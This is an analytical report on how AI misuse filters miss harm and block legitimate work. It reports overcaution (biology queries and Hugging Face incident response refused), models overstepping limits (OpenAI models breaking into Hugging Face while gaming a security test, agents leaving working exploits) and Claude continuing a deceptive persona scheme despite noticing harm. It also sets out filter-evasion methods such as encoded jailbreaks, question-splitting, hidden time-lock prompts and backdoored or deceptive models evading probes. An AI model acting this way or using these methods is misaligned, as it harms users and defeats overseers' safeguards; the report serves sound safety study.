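The company has since introduced classifiers designed to catch more work on high-yield explosives and conventional weapons. Adding filters after the fact is a general weakness of this approach, because developers can train a filter only on harms they have thought of, and they often learn about others from people who are already causing them. A model that refuses well may generalise and refuse to help with a harm that nobody listed.

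### Answers that depend on their context

Even on the subjects it covers, a filter can miss harmful content because it sees too little context. Anthropic's first output classifier could fail this way when it saw an answer without the conversation behind it. Sometimes even the whole conversation doesn't reveal the harm. The threat report describes a company in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas run by Claude exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep talking. The instructions to the model read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and no conversation showed that people were being deceived or charged. Claude stayed in character in nearly every conversation Anthropic sampled.

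Legitimate companion apps produce much the same text, so a filter that blocked these messages would also block those apps. In a few cases, including some in which a user had disclosed a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but continued anyway. A filter applied to the reasoning might have caught those cases. Investigators needed evidence from outside the conversations to recognise the whole operation, including the developers' documents and the network of accounts behind the apps.

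Harm can also be spread over several answers that are individually harmless. In one of Anthropic's cases, a buyer for the Russian defence industry made requests for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which looked routine.

### Dual-use research

The same difficulty is greatest in biology, because the dangerous text may be good science. A vaccine researcher needs to know which mutations help a virus escape the immune system, and so does someone who wants to make such a virus. If both ask the same question in the same words, a filter that reads only the text has to give both the same score.

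Suppose 1,000 people ask for the same analysis and one of them intends to misuse it. Whatever the threshold, the filter either blocks all 1,000 or none. If *p* is the share of people who would misuse the answer, *H* the harm from each misuse and *B* the benefit from each legitimate use, blocking does more good than harm only when:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If one requester in 1,000 is an attacker, blocking a response is justified only when the harm from answering an attacker is more than 999 times the benefit of answering a legitimate user. That is plausible for a pandemic virus but not for most of biology. The developer has to guess the share of attackers, the harm and the benefit, and a more accurate classifier would not provide any of them.

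Anthropic's threat report gives five examples from real use, all involving working scientists in countries where the company does not offer its service. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, so outsiders cannot check its account.

| Research | Possible benefit | Possible harm | What the filters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A grant proposal to study how chikungunya virus could spread more easily and evade immunity | Vaccines and treatments | A more dangerous virus | Blocked the requests |
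| Plans to adapt bird flu to mammals | Early recognition of a natural pandemic strain | Deliberate or accidental release of such a strain | Confined the work to weaker models |
| A grant proposal on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Weakened viruses | Transfer of the same ability to another virus | Did not act |
| A catalogue of venom peptides and a system for designing new ones | Painkillers and antidepressants | Paralysing agents | Mostly did not act |
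| Computer redesign of toxins | New therapies | New toxic agents | Mostly did not act |

The first two cases are partial successes. The filter blocked the chikungunya researchers' original proposal, but their research continued. They reached Claude through a platform whose developer served dozens of life scientists. The developer arranged for a competitor's model to receive the requests that Claude would refuse. Claude wrote much of the software for this arrangement, which the developer had presented as a remedy for over-refusal. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later gave editorial help with the research group's papers.

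In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 over several weeks. These older models had looser safeguards than stronger models, whose filters blocked this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that the two models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that a stronger model would have contributed much more. The filters therefore reduced the quality of the help but did not prevent it.

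Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus proposal in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments, the doses and the statistical plan. The filter allowed this because the planned experiments would weaken the virus by deleting a gene. But a reader who learns which gene's deletion weakens a virus also learns which gene to preserve or strengthen.

It is hard to say whether the last three cases count as misses. Anthropic says its filter mostly did not block the venom and toxin projects because it was designed to keep novices from recreating known weapons with catastrophic potential. The filter was correct by that standard, but someone who suspects a state weapons programme would count the same answers as serious failures. In the toxin case, the researcher told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which could be a sign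 of a weapons programme or of ordinary scientific or official secrecy.

Anthropic says it is not claiming that any of the scientists intended harm, and notes that scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet biological weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Scientists asked about their intent might therefore answer honestly and still be wrong.

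Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Scripps News reported all 35 as potentially concerning, but Anthropic described most as "ordinary civilian science" and said some had notable dual-use potential, without saying how many. Calculating a miss rate for dual-use research would require knowing how many projects were dangerous, and nobody has established that even for these 35.

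Anthropic often noticed these users for reasons other than the text. They had disguised their locations, created accounts with random email addresses or gone through resellers, and one grant named a military research institute. The company banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking its regional rules. These signals are useful but ambiguous, because a scientist in a country that Anthropic does not serve has to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless research.

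Security work raises the same problem, and some researchers propose to stop judging intent. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that nobody can reliably deduce a user's purpose from the request alone. In their example, three leading models refused one request and accepted another for exactly the same actions because the introductions differed.

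Their framework scores the task a user requests. The score depends on how much of an attack the model would carry out, how much damage the attack could do and how much expertise it requires. These are weighed against how much the answer would help a defender and how often legitimate users make such requests. The last factor is a rough estimate of *p*. The framework would make decisions more consistent, and a user could not change the outcome just by claiming a good purpose. It would still treat a defender and an attacker alike when they ask for the same thing, and Linder and colleagues say that a developer also needs controls that work across many requests.

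Anthropic has responded in part by widening its filters. Claude Fable 5 launched with restrictions on a broad range of dual-use biology, which may catch content that narrower filters would miss but also interrupt legitimate researchers. The company concludes that it also needs information about users and their institutions. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, expresses unease in Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, that companies are making such judgements for the whole of society without democratic oversight. Better information about users would not resolve that concern, because someone still has to decide which institutions to trust.

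### Agents, files and actions

An agent's final message may say only that the task is finished. By then the agent may have written a program, copied a database or sent an email. In one operation described in Anthropic's threat report, agents collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with hardly any human work. A filter that checked only the final message would have run after the agents had stolen the tokens.

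Trained refusals are also less reliable when a model has tools, as the earlier experiments found. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports a similar result from Anthropic's tests. In some settings where Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 operated a computer, they were more susceptible to misuse, and in some instances they knowingly gave small amounts of help to chemical weapons work. An agent therefore needs a filter that checks its commands and files as it works and acts before the damage is done.

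CyberDualEval, the security benchmark that tested ten models on software flaws, shows that a filter can act after the agent has already produced harmful content. Saebo and colleagues saved the files in each agent's workspace even when the attempt ended in a refusal. In 12 of the refused attempts, the workspace already contained a working attack or proof of concept.

| Model | Working exploits left behind | Working proofs of concept left behind | Average tokens used before a refusal |
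|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 | 5 | 246,873 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3 | 1 | 367,169 |

All six proofs of concept had a danger score of 3 or 4, so all 12 files came from requests that the researchers classed as risky. A coding agent usually works in a folder that the user controls, so stopping the conversation after the agent has written a file still leaves the user with it, although they might not realise that the file works.

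Twelve is probably an undercount, because the researchers had automatic checks for only 211 of the 860 requests for proofs of concept and exploits. Counting the leftover files as successes would also raise the benchmark's threat scores on the risky tasks, from 21.6% to about 26.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 41.4% to about 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Terra.

The models did very different amounts of work before refusing. GPT-5.6 Sol used 26,533 tokens on average, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, used 262. Neither left a working file in the tests, so an agent can use tens of thousands of tokens before refusing and still not finish. But an average can hide a few late refusals, which matter most because they give the agent more time to finish.

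An agent's earlier work can also change which safeguard stops it. In a small experiment with 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Terra keep its history as it moved from explaining a flaw to attacking it. The provider's filter stopped 35 attempts, compared with 43 when each attempt started without that history, while the model's own refusals rose from one to six. The share of risky tasks completed rose by 6 percentage points. These differences come from a single run and could be due to chance, but they don't suggest that keeping the history made the filter more effective.

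Acting sooner would prevent most leftover harmful content, but a filter that acts at the start of a task can assess only the request. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, whose services usually stopped almost immediately, refused even the proofs of concept that the researchers considered safe. A filter that waits for the code can distinguish a harmless crash from a working attack, but by then the attack may already be on the user's disk. The developer could check each file before the agent saves it somewhere the user can reach, but this requires control of the workspace as well as the model.

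## Are some misses unavoidable in principle?

Better training or more context could prevent many of a filter's misses. Since 2023, however, computer scientists have published proofs that, under certain conditions, no filter can block everything it should and let everything else through. The conditions concern what the filter can read, how much computing power it has and what counts as harmful. The proofs don't establish how often a real filter must fail.

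### Rules about what a program does

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes rules about wording from rules about meaning. A filter can apply a ban on a list of slurs exactly, because it only has to look for the words, but to apply a ban on malicious software it has to work out what a program would do.

The argument relies on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves in a certain way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. For example, a program might run a long calculation and then delete the user's files. It does harm only if the calculation finishes. A filter that always classified such programs correctly could therefore be used to determine whether any given calculation will ever finish, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this. Computer scientists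 call such problems undecidable.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) turns this into a general test. If a model can produce any text of any length, a perfect filter exists exactly when the rule it enforces is decidable. If the rule is undecidable, every filter, including one that is itself a language model, misjudges infinitely many texts, and any filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

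Real models have a maximum output length, so they can produce only finitely many texts. A perfect filter could in principle be a complete list of the forbidden texts, but no general method can produce that list for every length. Glukhov and his co-authors accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but they point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

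A filter can also make infinitely many errors without causing harm if nobody ever asks for the texts it misjudges. Amer and colleagues show that for any fixed pattern of use, some filter blocks every forbidden text and almost never blocks a permitted one. The theorem therefore sets no minimum error rate for ordinary traffic.

The undecidability proof also has little bearing on weapons instructions, which people read and carry out. It extends to written instructions, but only for a reader who follows every instruction exactly and has unlimited time and memory. So undecidability is mainly a concern for filters that judge code.

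A monitor can perfectly enforce a rule that forbids an agent from taking specific actions, provided it can see and stop every action. It only has to recognise each forbidden action just before it happens, not predict what the program will do. This doesn't work when the harm lies in the text itself, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

### Answers in a code the filter does not know

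Glukhov et al. give a second argument, which does apply to answers of limited length. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any code the user specifies, and the filter checks only the answer. For any harmless-looking answer, there is some code in which it stands for a harmful one, and the filter has no way to check whether the user has that code. If the rule forbids every text the user might be able to decode into something harmful, the filter has to block either everything or nothing.

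This rule is very strict because it treats a remote possibility of a hidden message as a certainty. A real filter can estimate how likely a hidden message is. The proof also assumes that the model applies the code without mistakes, but evading a filter often makes answers worse, as Anthropic's tests with science questions showed.

Glukhov and colleagues also note that the proof doesn't cover filters that read the request together with the answer. An exchange classifier can read the instructions that set up the code, which the proof assumes the filter doesn't have, but it may still fail to interpret them.

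### Harm assembled from permissible answers

Reading the whole conversation doesn't help if an attacker spreads the work over several conversations. For example, ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, but many of its parts also have ordinary uses. A user could obtain the parts separately and combine them, which Glukhov's team calls a mosaic prompt. The filter may judge every answer correctly and still fail to prevent the harm.

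In the extreme case they describe, a filter permits only two different answers. A model that follows instructions perfectly could still convey any text one digit at a time, using one answer to mean 0 and the other to mean 1. In principle, then, a completely safe filter could allow no more than one answer. But at eight digits per character, a text of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 conversations, and a provider that monitors its accounts would have a good chance of noticing.

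A mosaic attack also requires the user to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. A user who must already know the full text to request it letter by letter learns nothing from the output. The method is therefore most useful to someone who already understands the project and wants to save time. Novices, whom Anthropic's weapons filters are mainly meant to stop, would find it harder, although they might get the plan from another model.

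### How much each answer gives away

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested an attack in which a second model does the planning. It splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking ones, puts them to a more capable model and combines the answers. Because no single answer need be harmful, the researchers measure how much the attacker learns about the forbidden question:

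leakage = *p*(after) × log(*p*(after) / *p*(before))

Here *p*(before) and *p*(after) are the attacker's confidence in the correct answer before and after the attack. If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the leakage is only about 0.02. Confidence grows ninefold in both cases, but the second attacker still doesn't know the answer.

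The researchers used biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They chose questions that Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe and used the same filter to check the larger model's inputs and outputs. They then compared question splitting with PAIR, an automated jailbreak method.

| Attacker's model | Method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology | Flags per attack, chemistry |
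|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Splitting | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Splitting | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

Splitting extracted more information than PAIR and set off the filter less often. Three of the four differences in leakage were statistically significant, but the one for chemistry with Mistral could be due to chance. Each attack typically involved six exchanges, so even PAIR went mostly unflagged. The results show that information leaks, but not that it would be enough to cause harm, because answering a multiple-choice question is much easier than carrying out a dangerous project.

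The paper then asks what a filter would have to do to guarantee safety. Suppose it limits the expected leakage from any one answer to *ε*, whatever the attacker asks. Over *k* questions, the limit becomes:

total leakage ≤ *k* × *ε* + an allowance for connections between the answers

The allowance is zero if the answers are independent given what the attacker already believes. Keeping the total below 0.5 over 100 questions then requires an *ε* of 0.005.

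One way to meet the limit is to return the real answer only some of the time, and otherwise return a safe response such as a blank. The probability of a real answer is:

*t* = *ε* / (the largest expected leakage from any one answer)

If the most revealing answer leaks 1 unit and *ε* is 0.005, the user gets a real answer once in 200 tries. The expected benefit to legitimate users falls in the same proportion wherever the developer applies this method. The method would make a chatbot useless, and the researchers present it only as an example of one with a guarantee.

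A more selective filter could do better, but Glukhov and colleagues prove that it would still make the model somewhat less useful to legitimate users. A tight limit on leakage has little effect on users whose questions are unrelated to any forbidden one. The loss is greatest for users who want to learn the same thing as an attacker, as many vaccine researchers do. To enforce such a limit, a developer would also have to estimate what attackers already know and to recognise when several accounts belong to one person.

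### Input filters with less computing power than the model

Most filters are much smaller than the models they protect, to save time and money. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this size gap creates a weakness that better training cannot always remove.

Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. The best-known kind, from 1996, asks for the value of:

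*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

Here *n* is the product of two primes, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. Take *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *n* = 33, which is 3 × 11. Someone who doesn't know the two primes has to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping the remainder each time, to reach 16. The maker of the puzzle knows the primes, so they can replace the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, with its remainder after dividing by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. That remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is 16. Cryptographers believe that with very large primes, nobody without this shortcut can avoid the repeated squaring, even with many computers in parallel.

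In the proof, an attacker hides a harmful request inside a puzzle that looks like random digits, then uses those digits in place of random numbers to generate an ordinary-looking prompt. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model does not have time to solve the puzzle and cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one, so it can block the attack only by blocking harmless prompts too.

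The theorem shows that such a model exists, not that every model behaves this way. Ball and her co-authors built one that looks for hidden puzzles and admit that its behaviour may be "contrived". Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) goes further than the theorem when it says the results should hold for any filter-based system.

The researchers reply that an outside body, such as a regulator, may have to filter a model it cannot inspect. That body would need a filter that works for every possible model, so one counterexample shows that no such filter exists. This is a good argument against relying on outside filters alone, but a weaker one against filters run by a developer that trained the model and can examine it.

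Real models also share some of the weakness, because they can often understand disguised text that a small filter can't. The conference version of the work, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), tested two open filters on 1,097 jailbreak prompts, first as written and then in five encoded forms. Llama Guard 2 missed 34% of the plain prompts and between 66% and 88% of the encoded ones. ShieldGemma missed 79% of the plain prompts and between 78% and 92% of the encoded ones, so encoding made less difference. Quanta Magazine describes a related experiment in which disguised requests got past the input filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

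Neither filter is recent or was built specifically to detect help with weapons. The encoding test also covered only the request. An output filter can still read the model's answer if it is in plain language, however well the attacker disguised the question.

### Output filters and harm that nobody can recognise

Ball's team proves a separate theorem for output filters. It is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model. But it also assumes that the model is malicious and that neither the model nor the filter has access to the measure that determines which answers are harmful. That measure can represent an answer's real-world consequences, which may appear long after the filter has to decide.

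In the proof, the model's answer contains a hidden puzzle that takes too long for either the model or the filter to solve. The proof defines an answer as harmful if the puzzle contains a harmful message. No practical filter can distinguish the malicious model's answers from harmless ones.

Most weapons instructions don't meet the second assumption, because an attacker has to understand the answer to use it, and a filter can usually read what the attacker can read. The researchers say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a harder case is a long business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of customers. Harm is also hard to recognise in some dual-use biology, because it depends on what someone does with the research later.

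The paper also covers a malicious model that shares a secret key with an attacker. In that case, under a weaker cryptographic assumption, even an input filter with far more computing power than the model fails. This could matter if someone had planted a hidden behaviour in a model, but ordinary users have no such key.

Both versions of the paper conclude that external filters with no access to a model's internal workings cannot make it safe in every case. The 2025 version also concludes that a system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. The conference version has a narrower title, and its abstract leaves that claim out.

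### Whether a probe escapes the limit

An activation probe reads the model's internal states, so the theorem about weaker input filters doesn't directly apply to it. If the model decodes a hidden request, its internal states may contain the decoded meaning, which the probe can use without decoding the request itself. A probe can therefore use little compute and still catch hidden requests that a small text filter would miss.

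That removes an assumption of the proof, but it doesn't show that probes catch everything. Access to internal states helps only if the probe has learned to detect the relevant information. A simple probe only adds up weighted numbers, so it can miss information that the model represents in a more complicated way. Google's probe, for example, missed more of the disguised cyberattack requests than the text-reading model did.

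In a cascade like Anthropic's, a more powerful classifier at the second stage would not help with an attack the probe missed. Running a filter as capable as the model on every conversation would avoid the gap in computing power, but it could double the cost, and the developer would also have to make sure the filter was trustworthy.

A deliberately deceptive model would be harder to probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) discusses an earlier proof that, under a strong cryptographic assumption, someone who designs a model's hidden behaviour can make it impossible to defend against. The paper offers the hypothesis that standard safety training can unintentionally have the same effect as such an attacker. Critics could object that ordinary training does not produce cryptography by accident. For a developer worried about malicious users, that objection seems reasonable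 for now, since nobody has shown that ordinary training produces the kind of concealment the proof requires.

### What the proofs mean for a real service

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt (2026) studied filters with limited resources, combined with training that makes harmful answers rarer without making any of them impossible. In tests on several models, the rate of harmful outputs fell as the filters used more computation, but it levelled off above zero. That fits the theory, although it could also reflect the particular filters tested, and the rate might level off much lower with a better filter.

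A low average error rate can still hide a serious risk, because attackers choose their requests. Amer and colleagues give a simple lower bound:

expected loss per use ≥ *α* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *α* is the share of uses that come from attackers, *σ* is the chance an attacker gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and *λ* is the smallest loss such an answer causes. Suppose a service has ten million uses a day, one in a million comes from an attacker, and 1% of those attackers succeed. The service would give out a forbidden answer about once every ten days, even if its filter never made a mistake with an ordinary user.

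The bound doesn't depend on undecidability or cryptography. A developer can reduce *σ* with a better filter or *α* by banning attackers. Blocking every answer would bring *σ* to zero but make the filter useless. The theorems show that, for some rules, no filter can block everything forbidden and still let through everything permitted.

For this reason, Amer and his co-authors recommend against rules that forbid a system from ever producing content defined by its meaning or effect. They would instead specify a tolerated error rate, the kind of use it applies to and the assumed attacker. For weapons, a rate measured on ordinary conversations would not meet that standard because it leaves out the attacker, though Anthropic's bounty tests come closer.

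The paper also warns against assuming that blocking an answer is always safe. A filter strict enough to stop every forbidden answer might also withhold a warning about a danger or an idea needed for a remedy. The paper raises this as a possibility and doesn't claim that any existing filter has done it.

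## What legitimate use does filtering block, and at what price?

Most of what a weapons filter flags is harmless, even if the filter is very good, because so few chatbot users are trying to build a weapon. Most legitimate users never notice the filter, but it may make the model almost useless to a virologist.

### What a single flag is worth

Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its filter flags 0.05% of all exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones.

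| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| **Harmless** | 4,905 | 9,994,995 | 9,999,900 |
| **Total** | 5,000 | 9,995,000 | 10,000,000 |

The filter misses only 5% of the harmful exchanges and wrongly flags fewer than one harmless exchange in 2,000. Yet only 95 of its 5,000 flags are right, or about 2 in 100. In general:

share of flags that are right = *h* × *d* / *f*

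Here *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *d* is the share of those that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of all exchanges that it flags. Because *h* is tiny, a better catch rate barely raises the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. If the filter caught all 100 harmful exchanges and still raised 5,000 flags, the share would rise from 1.9% to 2.0%. If it still caught 95 but raised only 500 flags, the share would rise to 19%.

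A flag this weak can justify a mild response but not a severe one. The developer in the example interrupts about 52 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. That may be acceptable if the harmful exchange would help someone make a chemical weapon and an interruption delays a harmless user by a few minutes. Closing an account after one flag, or reporting its owner to the police, would affect thousands of innocent people every day.

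People could review the flags, but at five minutes each, 5,000 flags would take about 417 hours, a full day's work for 52 people. A second automatic check can reduce the number first. If it caught 95% of the harmful exchanges that reached it and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 90 correct flags and 49 false ones would remain, so roughly two flags in three would be correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but if one filter wrongly flags a chemistry question, another is likely to flag it too.

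The developer also has to guess how many exchanges are harmful, because nobody counts the ones the filter misses. If the true number were 10 instead of 100, fewer than 2 in 1,000 flags would mark a harmful exchange.

Even a careful investigation may not show whether flagged use was legitimate. Anthropic banned accounts in the five biology cases described earlier, though it could not determine whether the researchers intended harm, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic says it blocked potential AI bioweapon misuse* (2026).

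### What the published rates count

Anthropic has published three rates for filters on real traffic. They look comparable, but each one counts something different.

| Rate | System | Subjects covered | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | First-generation Constitutional Classifiers | Chemical weapons | Refusals added by the filters |
| 0.05% | Second-generation Constitutional Classifiers | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Queries the filter would have refused |
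| Under 5% | Claude Fable 5 at launch | Biology, chemistry, cyberattacks and distillation (using a model's answers to train a rival) | Sessions in which a weaker model took over |

The 0.05% comes from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. Cunningham and colleagues ran the new filter as a "shadow deployment", in which it scored real conversations without interrupting them. The rate includes correct refusals as well as false positives. If attackers are as rare as in the example, it is almost the same as the false positive rate, but the researchers did not check how many of the flagged queries were harmless.

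The fall from 0.38% to 0.05%, a drop of almost 90%, probably overstates what the new design achieved. The same paper reports that the researchers' own version of the first-generation design refused 0.073% of production traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that. Much of the larger drop may therefore come from differences in thresholds, training data or traffic.

Fable 5's rate looks a hundred times higher than the second-generation filter's 0.05%, mainly because it counts sessions with at least one flag, and a session can contain many exchanges. If each session had 20 exchanges and flags were independent, a 5% rate per session would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the second-generation filter's rate. The consequences of a flag also differ, since Fable 5's users still received an answer, although from a weaker model.

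The average block rate across all users is a poor measure of how often a filter blocks people who ask about a filtered subject. If 1% of a service's users were biologists and the filter stopped every one of their sessions, the overall block rate would still be about 1%. These rates also exclude questions that people have stopped asking. A biologist who learns that a model won't help may take the work elsewhere, which lowers the measured rate even though the filter has not improved.

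### Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its safeguards sent certain risky requests to Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. The safeguards affected a narrow set of requests in most fields but nearly all requests in biology.

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked", according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). The company's own assessments had found that the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. They also indicated that it could give a malicious user significant "uplift", meaning capabilities the user could not find anywhere else.

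Dangerous questions are hard to identify, so the company did not try to block only those. People who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic argues that sophisticated attackers know about this overlap and can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cites the US intelligence agencies' judgement that several states probably maintain offensive biological or chemical weapons programmes.

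Anthropic says that building and testing a precise filter would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. It chose a crude filter instead, so that programmers, lawyers and others outside biology could use the model at once. As a result, biologists faced a high rate of false positives, which the company says it expected.

The August announcement contains no count of the complaints that followed and no quotes from them, but its list of improvements shows who had been triggering the filter. People interpreting their lab results, asking about symptoms or studying biology should now see far fewer fallbacks, and healthcare professionals should get more help with clinical work. Even a cautious reviewer would have suspected few of these people of making weapons.

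To narrow the filter, Anthropic rewrote the rules in its constitution. The new version describes harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the rules.

The company describes the result with a diagram that arranges biology requests in four groups:

| Kind of request | At launch | After the August revision |
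|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmful | Blocked | Blocked |
| Dual-use | Blocked | Blocked |
| Very likely harmless but close to dual-use (the "safety margin") | Blocked | Many allowed, some still blocked |
| Clearly harmless | Many blocked | Mostly allowed |

In Anthropic's tests, the revision reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85% across its products. This figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining fallbacks are false positives. Anthropic counts blocking a dual-use request as correct, though a vaccine researcher who sent one would probably consider it a mistake.

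Professional biologists gained much less than patients and students. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company proposes to verify who the users are. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive filters. Verification lowers *h* in the earlier formula for this group, so a looser filter does less harm.

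Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, which is reassuring, but it published no miss rates with the revision. A filter can raise fewer false alarms because it distinguishes harmful from harmless text better, or because its developer has decided to let more through. Anthropic says its classifier has become better at subtle distinctions, and a more detailed constitution and retraining make this plausible. But users would notice the same 85% drop in fallbacks even if the share of harmful requests missed had risen from, say, 1% to 3%. To tell the two explanations apart, outsiders would need both versions' results on the same harmful requests, preferably including some from people trying to get past the filter.

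How much the user loses in each remaining fallback depends on the gap in ability between Fable 5 and Opus 5. Opus 5 is capable, and its answer to a question about blood test results may be nearly as good. On a difficult problem in protein design, the user loses the ability that made Fable 5 worth restricting. A wider gap makes fallback safer but also makes each false positive worse for the user.

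### Disease researchers and network defenders

Blocking a harmless request can cause harm when the person asking is trying to stop an outbreak or an attack. Two cases from 2026 suggest this has happened, although the evidence is much better for one than for the other.

In the weaker case, Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were trying to work with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. This comes from Digital Trends' summary of a Wall Street Journal investigation. The summary doesn't specify which Claude model was involved, how many researchers were affected, or whether the problem delayed any public health work.

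Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026) describes deaths in the hantavirus outbreak on the cruise ship Hondius and a week of global headlines by 11 May. That was four weeks before Fable 5 came out, so the filter responsible was probably on an older model with narrower safeguards. An anonymous forum post from the same month, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, is consistent with this. The user, pell, asked Claude Opus 4.7 how it would develop a hantavirus vaccine, and the service paused the chat and offered to continue it with the much older Sonnet 4. According to the notice pell received, the filters sometimes pause "normal, safe chats". One unverified post proves little, but a CDC researcher might well have asked the same question.

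OpenAI seems to have worried more about blocking legitimate questions. According to Digital Trends, its executives did not want ChatGPT to refuse too many questions about biology, since people in public health and drug discovery depend on the answers. That choice also had a downside. After an upgrade, hundreds of users began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons, and experts who later read some of the conversations reportedly judged part of the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned accounts involved in these exchanges.

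The evidence is much stronger in the case of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, because the company described the incident first-hand. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI later found that its own models had done this while trying to cheat on a security test. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack log contained more than 17,000 events, and the security team wanted AI agents to read all of it, reconstruct the order of events, identify which passwords and keys the attacker had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

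The team first tried leading models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. Hugging Face writes that the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models at first, but Fortune (2026) later reported, from a fuller account by the company, that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which had "refused a large part of that work".

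Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. Hugging Face says the agents then did in hours what would usually take days. OpenAI confirms part of this account, saying that Hugging Face had already begun containing the attack and reconstructing it with open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted it.

The episode delayed Hugging Face during an emergency, though its report doesn't give the length of the delay. The company had the hardware and skill to run a large model itself, which many hospitals and small businesses lack. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Running the model locally also has a privacy benefit, since neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left Hugging Face's systems.

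Hugging Face adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", but it is good evidence that the high refusal rates for safe security requests in CyberDualEval affect real work. It also suggests that false positives can hurt the developer, because they can push legitimate users toward a competing model with no outside filter. The original developer can then neither help with the work nor see how people use that model.

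### Judging the answer instead of the question

In the Hugging Face case, the alarming text was in the request. The answers the team wanted were mostly timelines and lists of damaged systems. A filter that checked only the answers might have let much of this work through, whereas an input filter had little to assess except pages of attack code.

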